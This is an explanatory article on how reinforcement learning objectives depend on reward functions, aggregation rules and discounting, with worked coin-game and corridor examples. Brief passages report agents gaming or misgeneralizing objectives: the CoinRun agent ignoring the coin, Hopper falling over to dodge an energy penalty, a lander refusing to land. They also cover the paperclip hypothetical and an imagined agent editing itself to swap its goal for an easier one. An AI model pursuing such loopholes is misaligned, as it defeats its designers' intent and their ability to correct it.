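# Fixing a rational agent's reward objective and specifying how reward is aggregated over time

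## Reward, return and what it means to fix an objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings, called the environment, respond, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going at that moment. Engineers have used the method for games, driving and stock trading, and they now use it to train language models. The agent's objective is to get as much reward as possible, but an agent that runs for a thousand steps receives a thousand rewards, so the objective is incomplete until someone specifies how to combine them into one number. The function that combines them is called the aggregation rule. Designers usually add the rewards up, but they could also average them or use only the lowest. Different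 rules can favour different behaviour, so specifying every reward in advance may not be enough to determine what the agent should do.

### The agent and its environment

The Two Coins Game, a small gambling game in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper that proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, contains all the parts of this problem. In each round, a machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. Then the next round begins.

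The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The possible actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is $1 or $0. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time, for instance "guessed one head, saw two; guessed one head, saw one". (Legg and Hutter write the rewards into the history as well. In this game that adds nothing, because the guess and the coins together determine the reward.)

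A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Formally, it is a function that takes in the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it is right half the time, while always guessing zero or always guessing two is right a quarter of the time. A more elaborate policy counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins look biased. The environment is a similar function, which takes in the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Multiplying the policy's and the environment's probabilities over every step of a history gives the probability of that history under the policy.

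Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish between a reward that the agent can work out from its own observations and one that an outside observer supplies. The observer is typically a designer who has a goal in mind for the agent and may see more than the agent does.

### Three choices behind one objective

Whoever designs a player for this game has to decide what to score, how scores over time combine, and what to do about luck. The reward function settles what to score. The aggregation rule, G, turns a sequence of rewards into one number, the return. Luck comes in because the same policy can lead to different returns on different occasions, and the usual treatment is to take the expected value: the average of the return over everything that could happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Put together, the agent's task is to find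 the policy that will

maximise E[G(r₁, r₂, r₃, …)],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and E stands for the expected value.

An example shows that these choices are separate. Suppose the game lasts three rounds, the coins are fair, and the player may also pass, which pays 40 cents for certain (an option Legg and Hutter's game doesn't have). If the prize is $1, rewards are summed over the rounds, and policies are compared by expected value, the best policy is to guess one head every time. Changing any one of these three choices while keeping the other two can make passing every time the best policy.

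| Reward for a correct guess | Aggregation rule | Treatment of chance | Always guess one head | Always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Sum | Expected value | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| $0.50 | Sum | Expected value | $0.75 | $1.20 |
| $1 | Minimum | Expected value | $0.125 | $0.40 |
| $1 | Sum | Worst case | $0 | $1.20 |

When the return is the lowest of the three rewards, guessing does badly because the return is $1 only if all three guesses are right, which happens one time in eight. Someone who watched the player pass three times could not tell which of the changes its designer had made.

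The order of E and G in the formula matters too. If the rule is the maximum, only the best round counts. Over three rounds, the expected best reward is 87.5 cents, since the player loses every round only one time in eight. Taking the expected reward of each round first, and then the maximum, gives 50 cents. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early method for maximising peak reward, published by Quah and Quek in 2006, made this swap and so optimised a different quantity from the one intended.

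Tang and colleagues propose leaving the reward function alone and varying only the aggregation rule. They show in a toy environment with three possible paths that the best path can depend on whether the rule is the sum, the mean or the maximum, even though the rewards stay the same. They have in mind practical cases where a sum is the wrong summary. A chemist searching for a drug needs one excellent compound, not many mediocre ones. For a self-driving car, the worst moment of the trip may matter more than the average one. A designer could try to get the same effect by rewriting the rewards, but Tang and colleagues object that this often means enlarging the state, the information on which the agent bases its choice. Rewards also often have a meaning (dollars, in the coin game), and rewriting them loses that meaning.

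Textbooks often reserve "return" for one rule for aggregating reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. In the general form above, the return is whatever number G gives, and the discounted sum is one case. Even in this case, the designer must still choose γ, which Murphy says is "up to the agent designer, just like the design of the reward function". His example is a corridor of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end and 0 for everything else. With γ at 0, an agent has a reason to move towards the rewarding cell only if it is next to it. With γ at 1, an agent in the middle of the corridor has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can eventually collect the same reward either way. With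 γ at 0.9, the shortest path is best.

Objectives can vary just as much in how they treat chance. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent whose score is its average return minus a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the return scatters around its average. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the two random outcomes are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average return of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of exactly 1. If the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, the second policy scores higher. The agent then does best by choosing 0 after a first reward of 1, giving up reward only to make its return predictable, and it has to remember the first reward to do this.

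### Three senses of a fixed objective

Legg and Hutter introduced reward to answer the question of how an agent could know what its goal is. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, and direct explanation does not get far even with a dog or a cat. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always aims to maximise reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed", but what earns reward can vary, and may be winning a game or solving a puzzle. They compare the agent to an animal in training. In a narrow sense the animal always has the same goal, perhaps to get more treats, but the trainer decides which trick earns one.

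This sense of "fixed" is weaker than it may seem. Every agent gets the same instruction, to maximise reward, but the instruction is incomplete. Legg and Hutter say that maximising reward "could mean several different things", and they compare two agents whose rewards arrive at different times. A designer might want at least three stronger things from a fixed objective.

Fixing an agent's objective can mean three things. The first is that the designers have specified it completely. They have stated the reward function, the aggregation rule and the treatment of chance, which together determine, for any two policies in a known environment, which one scores higher or whether they tie. The second is that the agent keeps the objective, even if it can rewrite the part of its own program that holds it. The third is that training instils the objective, so that the trained system pursues what its designers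 used as the objective in training, including in situations that training did not cover.

A fixed objective can still be a bad one. Murphy repeats Nick Bostrom's example of an agent whose user rewards it for making as many paper clips as possible. The agent converts the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to add constraints. That objective could be definite, and the agent could adopt it and keep it forever.

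Any of the three can also hold while the other two fail. An objective can be specified without training instilling it, as happened in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was worth 10 and everything else 0. An objective can hardly be more explicit, and with one coin per level, summing rewards and taking their maximum give the same result. Yet when the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The coin had always been at the end during training, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which of the two was the goal. Because the agent never had the designers' objective, it can't be said to have kept it either.

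The same researchers found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over just the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find them anywhere. These are small agents in an old game, so the results show that the gap is possible but not how wide it is in current systems.

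An agent can keep an objective that nobody fully specified. For example, the designer of a hand-written planning program for the coin game might enter the prizes without thinking about how rewards combine, so the program uses its software library's default rule. If the program can edit its own settings but leaves them alone, it keeps an objective that its designer only half chose. Training didn't instil that objective either, because the program plans by calculation and was never trained.

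Training can also instil a goal that nobody has written down. Murphy describes MineDojo, a project on training agents to follow instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in the video game Minecraft. It is hard to tell from one moment of play whether an agent has done this, so the researchers trained a separate model on many videos with accompanying text and used its score for how well the last few frames matched the instruction as the reward. An agent could learn from that signal to shear sheep, and do it reliably in new surroundings, without anyone having defined shearing. If the agent later gained the ability to edit itself and swapped this goal for an easier one, training would still have instilled the original goal, even though no designer had fully specified it and the agent did not keep it.

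So an argument about one sense of fixing an objective does not carry over to the others. A proof that a rational agent would protect its objective from change does not show which objective a trained system has. Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agents pursue the coin, but it would not have helped a designer choose an aggregation rule.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of the field starts from a claim that makes part of this choice in advance. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues trace to 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the signal being reward. (A scalar is a single number.)

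People usually discuss the hypothesis as a claim that one number per step can capture everything a person or machine might be trying to do. But its wording also constrains the designer's other two choices, since "expected value" is a way to treat chance and "cumulative sum" is a rule for aggregating reward. Only the reward function is left entirely open, and the claim is that some reward function will always suffice.

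That claim is disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it one of three dogmas of the field and proposes to relax them. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that it fails for tasks with several objectives, tasks that require caution about risk, and what they call modal tasks, at least if the reward must be a single number that depends only on the latest step (a Markov reward). Bowling and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when a goal, understood as a set of preferences over what might happen, satisfies certain axioms.

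To get there, they interpreted "cumulative sum" broadly. Each step has its own discount factor between 0 and 1, and a reward's weight is the product of the factors of all earlier steps. If every factor is 1, the result is total reward, and they show that average reward fits the same scheme. A constant factor below 1 gives the ordinary discounted sum. A factor that repeatedly drops to 0 divides the interaction into episodes, bounded stretches after which the counting of reward restarts. This scheme covers most of what practitioners use, but not every way of aggregating reward. Without changing the rewards, no choice of weights makes the sum equal the minimum or maximum reward. A designer who accepts the hypothesis also still has to choose the weights.

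## What the instruction to maximise reward leaves open

Legg and Hutter compare two agents, a steady one and an explorer. The steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. The explorer spends its first 80 steps trying out actions, earning an average of only 0.2 a step, and by then it knows how to earn 1.0 at every step.

After 100 steps the steady agent has a total of 90, and the explorer has 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.0 = 36. The explorer was 56 behind at step 80 but gains 0.1 a step from then on, so it catches up 560 steps later, at step 640, when both agents have 576. After 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Asking for the highest total therefore doesn't settle which agent is better unless the number of steps is also specified.

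A discounted sum needs a discount factor instead of an end date. The steady agent's return is 0.9/(1 − γ). The explorer gets 0.2 a step, plus another 0.8 a step after the first 80 steps, so its return is (0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰)/(1 − γ). The explorer's return is higher only if γ⁸⁰ is greater than 0.875, which means γ must exceed about 0.9983. Of two common settings, 0.99 therefore favours the steady agent and 0.999 favours the explorer.

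| Aggregation rule | Steady agent | Explorer | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total after 100 steps | 90 | 36 | Steady agent |
| Total after 1,000 steps | 900 | 936 | Explorer |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 90 | 55.8 | Steady agent |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 900 | 938.5 | Explorer |
| Average reward in the long run | 0.9 | 1.0 | Explorer |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 1.0 | Explorer |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | Steady agent |

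The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still matter. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99, 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999, and about 600 steps at the tipping point between the two agents. Legg and Hutter remark that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. In their view, discounting only turns the problem of weighing early reward against late reward into the problem of choosing a parameter.

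### The main aggregation rules

Two rules for aggregating reward dominate in practice. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard objective as the expected total reward over a finite number of steps or, for a task with no end, the expected discounted sum of rewards. Designers can also use other rules. In the table below, T is the number of steps in a run.

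| Rule | Return | A task it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | A game with a set number of rounds, scored in points |
| Discounted sum | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | Reaching a goal, the sooner the better |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T | A continuing job in which late rewards count as much as early ones |
| Maximum | the largest of r₁, …, r_T | Searching for one excellent drug compound |
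| Minimum | the smallest of r₁, …, r_T | Routing data through a network, where the slowest link limits the whole path |
| Sharpe ratio | mean of the rewards divided by their standard deviation | Investing for steady gains |

If every run has the same length, ranking runs by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by mean reward. The two rankings can differ when the agent's actions affect how long a run lasts. *SeekJudge* (2026), a method for training agents that operate computers, averages its scores for individual steps so that length alone does not raise a run's score.

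An extra step raises the total if its reward is positive, and raises the mean if its reward is above the mean so far. It can never lower the maximum or raise the minimum, so an agent that maximises the minimum gains nothing by continuing, however good later rewards are.

The Sharpe ratio comes from finance. Its standard deviation measures how widely the rewards within one run scatter around their mean. The variance penalty that Bowling and colleagues discuss applies instead to how the return varies from one run to the next, so it belongs to the treatment of chance. The Sharpe ratio is undefined for the steady agent, whose rewards don't vary, because their standard deviation is zero. The ratio can also fall when a reward rises. Rewards of 1 and 1.1 have a ratio of 21, while rewards of 1 and 5 have a ratio of 1.5.

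Two of the three paths in Tang and colleagues' toy environment have two steps, and the other has three. The highest return in each column is in bold.

| Rewards along the path | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | **9** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | **4** | 4 | **4** |
| 0, 6 | 6 | 3 | **6** | 0 |

Each path is best under at least one rule. Discounting the sum can also change which path is best. When γ is above about 0.88, the path with rewards of 1, 3 and 5 still has the highest return, but below that, the path with two rewards of 4 has a higher return.

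### How an agent can learn under another rule

The discounted sum is popular partly because it is easier to compute. An agent can't list and score every possible future, but it can use the fact that the return from the present step onwards is the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. The Bellman equation applies this relation to expected returns. With it, an agent can start with a rough estimate of the return from each situation and correct that estimate using the reward it receives and its estimate for the next situation. *To the Max* (2024), which proposes maximising the highest reward, calls the equation foundational for all state-of-the-art algorithms and concludes that a maximum rule is usable only if it has its own equation of this kind.

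*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets the value of an action to the expected value of whichever is larger, the present reward or γ times the value of the next action. This can give the wrong answer because the value of the next action is already an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a player in the coin game passes for 40 cents and then guesses once for a dollar, with no discounting. The guess is worth 50 cents on average, so the formula gives the larger of 40 and 50 cents, which is 50. But the player's best reward will be a dollar half the time and 40 cents the other half, an average of 70 cents. According to Tang and colleagues, *To the Max* deals with this kind of error by adding variables to the state.

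Tang and colleagues generalise the shortcut to many rules. Their recipe consists of a starting value, an update that takes in one more reward, and a final step that turns the result into the return. For the discounted sum, the starting value is 0, the update multiplies the running figure by γ and adds the new reward, and the final step leaves the result unchanged. The mean needs two running figures, a count and a total. If we work backwards along the path with rewards 1, 3 and 5, the pair starts at (0, 0) and becomes (1, 5), then (2, 8), then (3, 9), and the final step divides 9 by 3. The median does not fit the recipe, because no fixed set of running figures is enough to compute it.

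Tang and colleagues used this recipe to adapt Q-learning, PPO and TD3, three widely used learning algorithms. An ordinary Q-learning agent stores one estimate of future return for each action in each state. The adapted agent instead stores the running figures and converts them into a return when it has to choose an action.

Even when a return can be computed one reward at a time, an agent may not be able to choose its actions that way. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give three conditions that together make it possible. Some summary of the history must be enough to predict what happens next, and the return must build up step by step. The treatment of chance must also be compatible with the way the return builds up, so that the agent can combine a reward it already has with the expected value of the rest.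 Expected value is compatible with adding but not with taking a minimum, because two gambles with the same average can have different effects on the lowest reward.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent needs to remember its first reward to choose the best action. The agent aims to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1, with equal probability. The agent then chooses between two actions, one of which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Suppose the other action always gives 0. After a first reward of 1, the expected minimum is 0.7 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the agent should choose the risky action. After a first reward of −1, the minimum can't rise above −1, and the risky action only adds a chance of −2,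 so the agent should choose the safe action. An agent that doesn't remember its first reward can't do both. With these numbers, its expected minimum is −0.2 at best, compared with −0.15 for an agent that remembers.

Nägele and colleagues report that earlier methods failed on their example because those methods left out this memory. One of them, published by Cui and Yu in 2023, covers the minimum and some similar rules, but only in environments without randomness. Rosas and colleagues say more generally that when one of the conditions fails, adding information to the state can often restore the shortcut.

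### What agents do under each rule

Tang and colleagues begin their experiments with a grid of three rows and four columns. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-right. Each move has a penalty that depends on the square and the direction, and the move into the goal gives a reward of 10. With a discounted sum and γ at 0.9, the best route follows the top row and then goes down, with penalties of 4, 1, 2 and 1 before the goal. With a discounted minimum, the best route goes down first and then along the bottom row, with penalties of 3, 2, 2 and 2. The second route has a larger total penalty but avoids the largest single one. With a discounted maximum, the penalties make no difference, and every five-move route to the goal ties at 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. The agent then prefers a short route only because of the discount.

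They then trained agents in three physics simulations, with four random seeds for each rule. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft earns reward for approaching a landing pad, landing softly and staying upright, and is penalised for using fuel and hitting the ground hard. Agents trained on the discounted sum learned a smooth descent, which took 10 seconds in the sample run. Agents trained on the discounted maximum fired their engines aggressively, often flew erratically, and were more likely to crash. Those trained on the minimum were cautious, and their sample run lasted until the simulation cut it off at 33 seconds. When the rule subtracted the variance of the rewards from the discounted sum, the lander stayed in the air until time ran out. It avoided landing because a good landing brings a large positive reward and a crash a large negative one, and both increase the variance.

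Maximising the minimum reward had a stranger effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper earns a bonus for staying upright and more for moving forward, and it loses reward for using energy. An agent trained on the minimum stopped using its joints and fell over almost at once. Tang and colleagues explain that the energy penalty usually caused the lowest reward, so the agent avoided it by doing nothing. The reward formula also contains no penalty for falling. A fall ends the run, which reduces the total reward the robot can earn but doesn't lower the minimum. Maximising the minimum therefore makes an agent safer only if dangerous moments have low rewards.

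These results show that the rule can change behaviour in small simulations, sometimes drastically. They are weaker evidence that the new methods optimise exactly the intended objective. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, because PPO chooses actions partly at random, their version of it effectively aggregates expected rewards instead of computing the expected value of the aggregate. This swaps E and G, as in the coin game. They argue that both objectives are legitimate, which may be true, but a designer who wants one could end up with the other.

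Their one test on real data uses the same algorithm to divide money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, aiming for a high Sharpe ratio, with prices from 2006 to 2021. Earlier trading programs optimised an approximation of this ratio that gives a reward at each step. In test years not used for training, the method of Tang and colleagues reached an average ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for the approximation. But the standard deviations across five random seeds were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively, so the differences between the methods are no larger than the variation between seeds.

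Nägele and colleagues had run their own comparison on the same task. In the training years, optimising the exact ratio gave 13.33, against 10.51 for the approximation. That advantage disappeared in the test years, when the figures were 0.51 and 0.53. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the programs had learned the peculiarities of the years they trained on.

### Is the rule a technical detail?

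One could object that these examples were built to make the rules disagree, and that in ordinary work the rule is a technical setting, like the learning rate. Results from two environments give this some support. In CoinRun, the sum and the maximum were equivalent. In Lunar Lander, adding the discounted maximum to the discounted sum made little difference to the agent's behaviour, because reaching the goal produces both a high total and a high peak.

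If two runs have the same length and one has at least as high a reward at every step, then the total, the discounted sum, the mean, the maximum and the minimum all rank that run at least as high. The Sharpe ratio may not, as in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 5. The other rules can disagree only when there is a trade-off, as there often is in tasks that need planning. One run might give up reward now for more later, have a worse average but a better peak, or take longer to reach a higher total.

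Even a discount factor very close to 1 can matter. *IterResearch* (2025), a method for training agents that research a question over many steps, sets γ to 0.995. If two runs both reach the right answer, one in 5 steps and the other in 20, the third step of the shorter run is 2 steps from the end and earns 0.995², or about 0.990. The third step of the longer run is 17 steps from the end and earns about 0.918, so the same step earns 7.8% more in the shorter run. In tests of the method's components, average run length fell by a modest 5.7%. The designers chose γ partly to produce this effect, so the discount factor was part of the task specification.

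### Changing the rewards instead

A more serious objection is that designers don't need other rules, because they can keep the sum and change the rewards. To make an agent maximise its highest reward, for example, a designer can give it the first reward in full and after that only the amount by which each new reward exceeds the best so far. Rewards of 1, 3 and 5 would become 1, 2 and 2, which add up to the original maximum of 5. Nägele and colleagues prove that a version of this, in which the reward at each step is the change in the return so far, works for any rule on runs of finite length. The agent also has to remember whatever the calculation needs from past rewards, which is the best reward so far for the maximum, and the number of rewards and their total for the mean.

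So the objection is correct in principle as long as the designer makes the conversion exactly, but a rougher substitute can give a worse result. Nägele and colleagues trained Lunar Lander agents to land well while keeping their top speed low. One group lost reward in proportion to its highest speed during the run. The other lost reward at every step in proportion to the square of its current speed, which is the obvious way to express the speed goal as a sum. At every penalty setting tested, the first group achieved a better compromise between the two goals.

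The exact conversion also depends on which rule will add up the new rewards. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about rewards for each step's improvement, which add up to the intended objective only if there is no discounting. Converted for the maximum, the rewards on the three paths become 1, 2, 2 for the first, 4, 0 for the second and 0, 6 for the third. Their plain sums are 5, 4 and 6, as intended. If the learning program discounts them with γ at 0.6, the returns become 2.92, 4 and 3.6, so the second path ranks best even though it has the lowest maximum. A designer can build the choice of rule into the rewards only after finding out which rule the agent already uses.

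## Discounted, total and average reward in tasks without an end

Nägele and colleagues' conversion works on runs of finite length, but many tasks never finish. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) give the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre. They call these continuing tasks, because the agent acts in one unending run instead of a series of episodes.

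A plain sum of rewards can't rank policies in a task without an end. If Legg and Hutter's two agents never stop, the steady agent's 0.9 a step and the explorer's eventual 1.0 a step both add up to infinity, and so would 0.001 a step. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat infinite totals as incomparable with each other and with finite totals.

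### Three repairs and what each leaves out

A designer can discount the rewards, average them, or compare running totals as they grow.

Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also makes the agent neglect rewards far beyond its effective horizon. If no reward exceeds 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step, starting 1,000 steps from now and continuing forever, is worth only 0.0043 today, so the agent would give up all of it for an extra 0.005 now.

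The long-run average has the opposite defect, since no finite stretch of rewards affects it, however bad. An agent that loses 1,000 at each of its first million steps and then earns 1 at every step has an average reward of 1. It therefore ranks equal to an agent that earned 1 from the start and above one that earned 0.999 from the start.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average can also jump when a policy barely changes. Suppose a machine earns 1 a step until it breaks and 0 forever after. A policy that never risks breaking it has an average of 1. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it at each step has an average of 0, because the machine will eventually break. A policy that breaks it immediately also has an average of 0.

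The long-run average reward does not always exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, and so on. The average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it never converges.

Under the third repair, one agent is better than another if its running total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. The explorer is better than the steady agent because its total is larger from step 641 onwards. Finite losses affect the ranking when averages tie, so the agent with the terrible first million steps now ranks below the one that earned 1 throughout. It still ranks above the agent that earned 0.999, which it overtakes after about a trillion steps. The rule gives a reward the same weight however late it arrives.

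Comparing running totals leaves some pairs of agents unranked. If one agent receives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on while another receives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, each keeps overtaking the other and neither stays ahead. There may also be no best policy. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at a time of its choosing, and the reward is (k − 1)/k if it acts at step k. Waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward, so every policy that acts is worse than one that acts later, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

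### Raising the discount factor

A designer who likes discounting but wants the far future to count could set the discount factor γ very close to 1. Naik and colleagues describe a small environment where the value of γ matters. The agent repeatedly chooses between going left, for an immediate reward of 1, and going right, for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes return to the start after five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step and the 2 on the fifth. The average reward per step is 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right. The discounted sum favours right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.84.

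David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a threshold like this always exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions. Some policy is optimal for every γ between the threshold and 1, and researchers call it Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik lay out the proof:

1. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the discounted return is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Always going left, for example, has a return of 1/(1 − γ⁵), and always going right has 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵).
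2. The difference between two such returns is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the ranking of the two policies can change only there.
3. There are finitely many such policies and states, so one of these crossing points is the closest to 1. Beyond it no ranking changes, and a policy that is optimal there stays optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, and it accounts for some rewards that the average ignores. Dewanto and Gallagher explain this with a formula that splits the discounted return into the average reward divided by 1 − γ, a second term that doesn't depend on γ, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The second term is the reward the agent gained or lost, relative to its eventual rate, before it reached that rate. The explorer spends 80 steps earning 0.8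 per step less than its eventual rate, so its second term is −64. At γ = 0.999 the first two terms give 1,000 − 64 = 936, close to the exact 938.5. The second term ranks policies that have the same average, and further terms break any remaining ties.

The theorem requires a finite environment. In Hutter's waiting example, the reward depends on the date, so there are infinitely many situations to distinguish, and no single policy is optimal for every γ near 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 does best to act at step 10 or 11, while one with γ = 0.9999 does best to act at step 100 or 101.

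Even in a finite environment, the designer has to know where the threshold is. If the routes in the two-choice example took 100 steps instead of five, γ would have to exceed 0.993, and with 1,000 steps, 0.9993. Naik and colleagues argue that the threshold is hard to estimate because it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. Choosing a very high γ to be safe is impractical because most algorithms that learn discounted returns become less stable as γ approaches 1.

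Trying a few values of γ until the best policy seems to stop changing can also mislead. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 0, then 6, then −8, with no reward afterwards. The second action's return is 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the best action changes from the first to the second and back again as γ rises. They prove that the ranking of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

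They also use the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities to derive a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough. This value is extremely conservative. For five states, with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 and rewards in multiples of 0.1 between −1 and 1, it gives an effective horizon of about 4 × 10¹⁴¹ steps.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improve such guarantees in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, but some problems do need a very long horizon. They cite earlier constructions in which n states require on the order of 2 to the power n/3 steps, or about a billion steps for 90 states. If nothing is random and the designer wants only the best average, a horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough, where rewards are whole numbers and W is the largest. In the five-step version of the two-choice example, which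 has nine states, that comes to 11,664 steps, although about six would be enough.

### When the agent can go round in circles

Many designers want the highest total reward and use a discounted sum only because it makes training more stable. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, study what designers lose by this substitution. In their example, an agent moves from a first state to a second for a reward of −1. From there it can finish the task for another −1 or return to the first state for a reward equal to the discount factor γ.

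With γ at 0.99, finishing gives a total of −2, while circling loses 0.01 on every lap, so its total is minus infinity. But circling has the best discounted return, −1 compared with −1.99 for finishing, because the agent collects 0.99 soon and the next loss always comes later.

Yin and colleagues say this happens however close γ is to 1. That is true of their example only because one of the rewards equals γ, so changing γ also changes the environment. If we hold that reward at 0.99 and raise γ alone, finishing becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.9967. So no single γ below 1 is safe for every environment, but raising γ can still work in a given one.

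Their general result is an upper limit on how much total reward an agent can lose by training on the discounted sum. Part of this limit doesn't shrink however well the agent learns. That part is proportional to the length of the longest possible run divided by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For runs of up to 1,000 steps and γ at 0.99, the ratio is 10. If an agent can circle forever, the limit is infinite.

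One proposed remedy is to add a bonus for finishing. In the example, with γ at 0.99, any bonus above about 1.01 makes finishing the better choice under the discounted sum. The bonus adds the same amount to the total reward of every run that finishes, so it doesn't change how those runs compare on total reward.

### A horizon that grows with age

A constant discount factor γ limits the agent to one horizon for its whole life. Hutter studies a more general scheme in which each time step has its own weight. The weights never increase over time, and their sum is finite. At step k, the agent's discounted value is the weighted average of all rewards from that step onwards. Its horizon is the sum of the weights from step k onwards divided by the weight at step k, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when the discount factor is constant.

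Hutter asks what happens to this value as the agent gets older. His main theorem says that if the long-run average and the discounted value both settle to a limit, the two limits are equal. This holds for every weighting of this kind and every bounded sequence of rewards. Whether the limits exist depends on the horizon:

- If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, then whenever the average has a limit, so does the discounted value.
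- If it grows at most in proportion to age, then whenever the discounted value has a limit, so does the average.

A horizon exactly proportional to age meets both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

Suppose the rewards come in runs that grow by one each time: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average settles at 1/2, but under a constant γ the discounted value keeps moving between close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. If the horizon grows with the agent's age, it always covers many runs, and the discounted value also settles at 1/2.

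The theorem compares two measurements of one sequence of rewards, so it doesn't imply that agents maximising the two quantities would behave alike. In the two-choice example, an agent that always goes left has an average reward of 0.2, but under a constant γ its discounted value cycles every five steps without converging, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Legg and Hutter considered a weighting of this kind for their measure of intelligence, in which the reward at step i has weight 1/i². An agent of age k then places about half of the remaining weight on the next k steps. They compared this with people, who at age k usually don't plan more than perhaps k years ahead. The table shows how many steps ahead an agent must look to cover half of the remaining weight.

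| Weight of the reward at step i | At age 10 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step 2,000, then 0 | about 995 steps | about 500 steps |
| 0.95 to the power i | about 14 | about 14 |
| 1/i² | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1/i to the power 1.5 | about 30 | about 3,000 |

In the two-choice example, an agent using 1/i² goes left at steps 1 and 6, because waiting four steps for a reward of 2 is not yet worthwhile. From step 11 it always goes right. If the routes took 100 steps, it would go left three times, then right from step 301 on. In both cases it finds the better route without its designer needing to know the delay.

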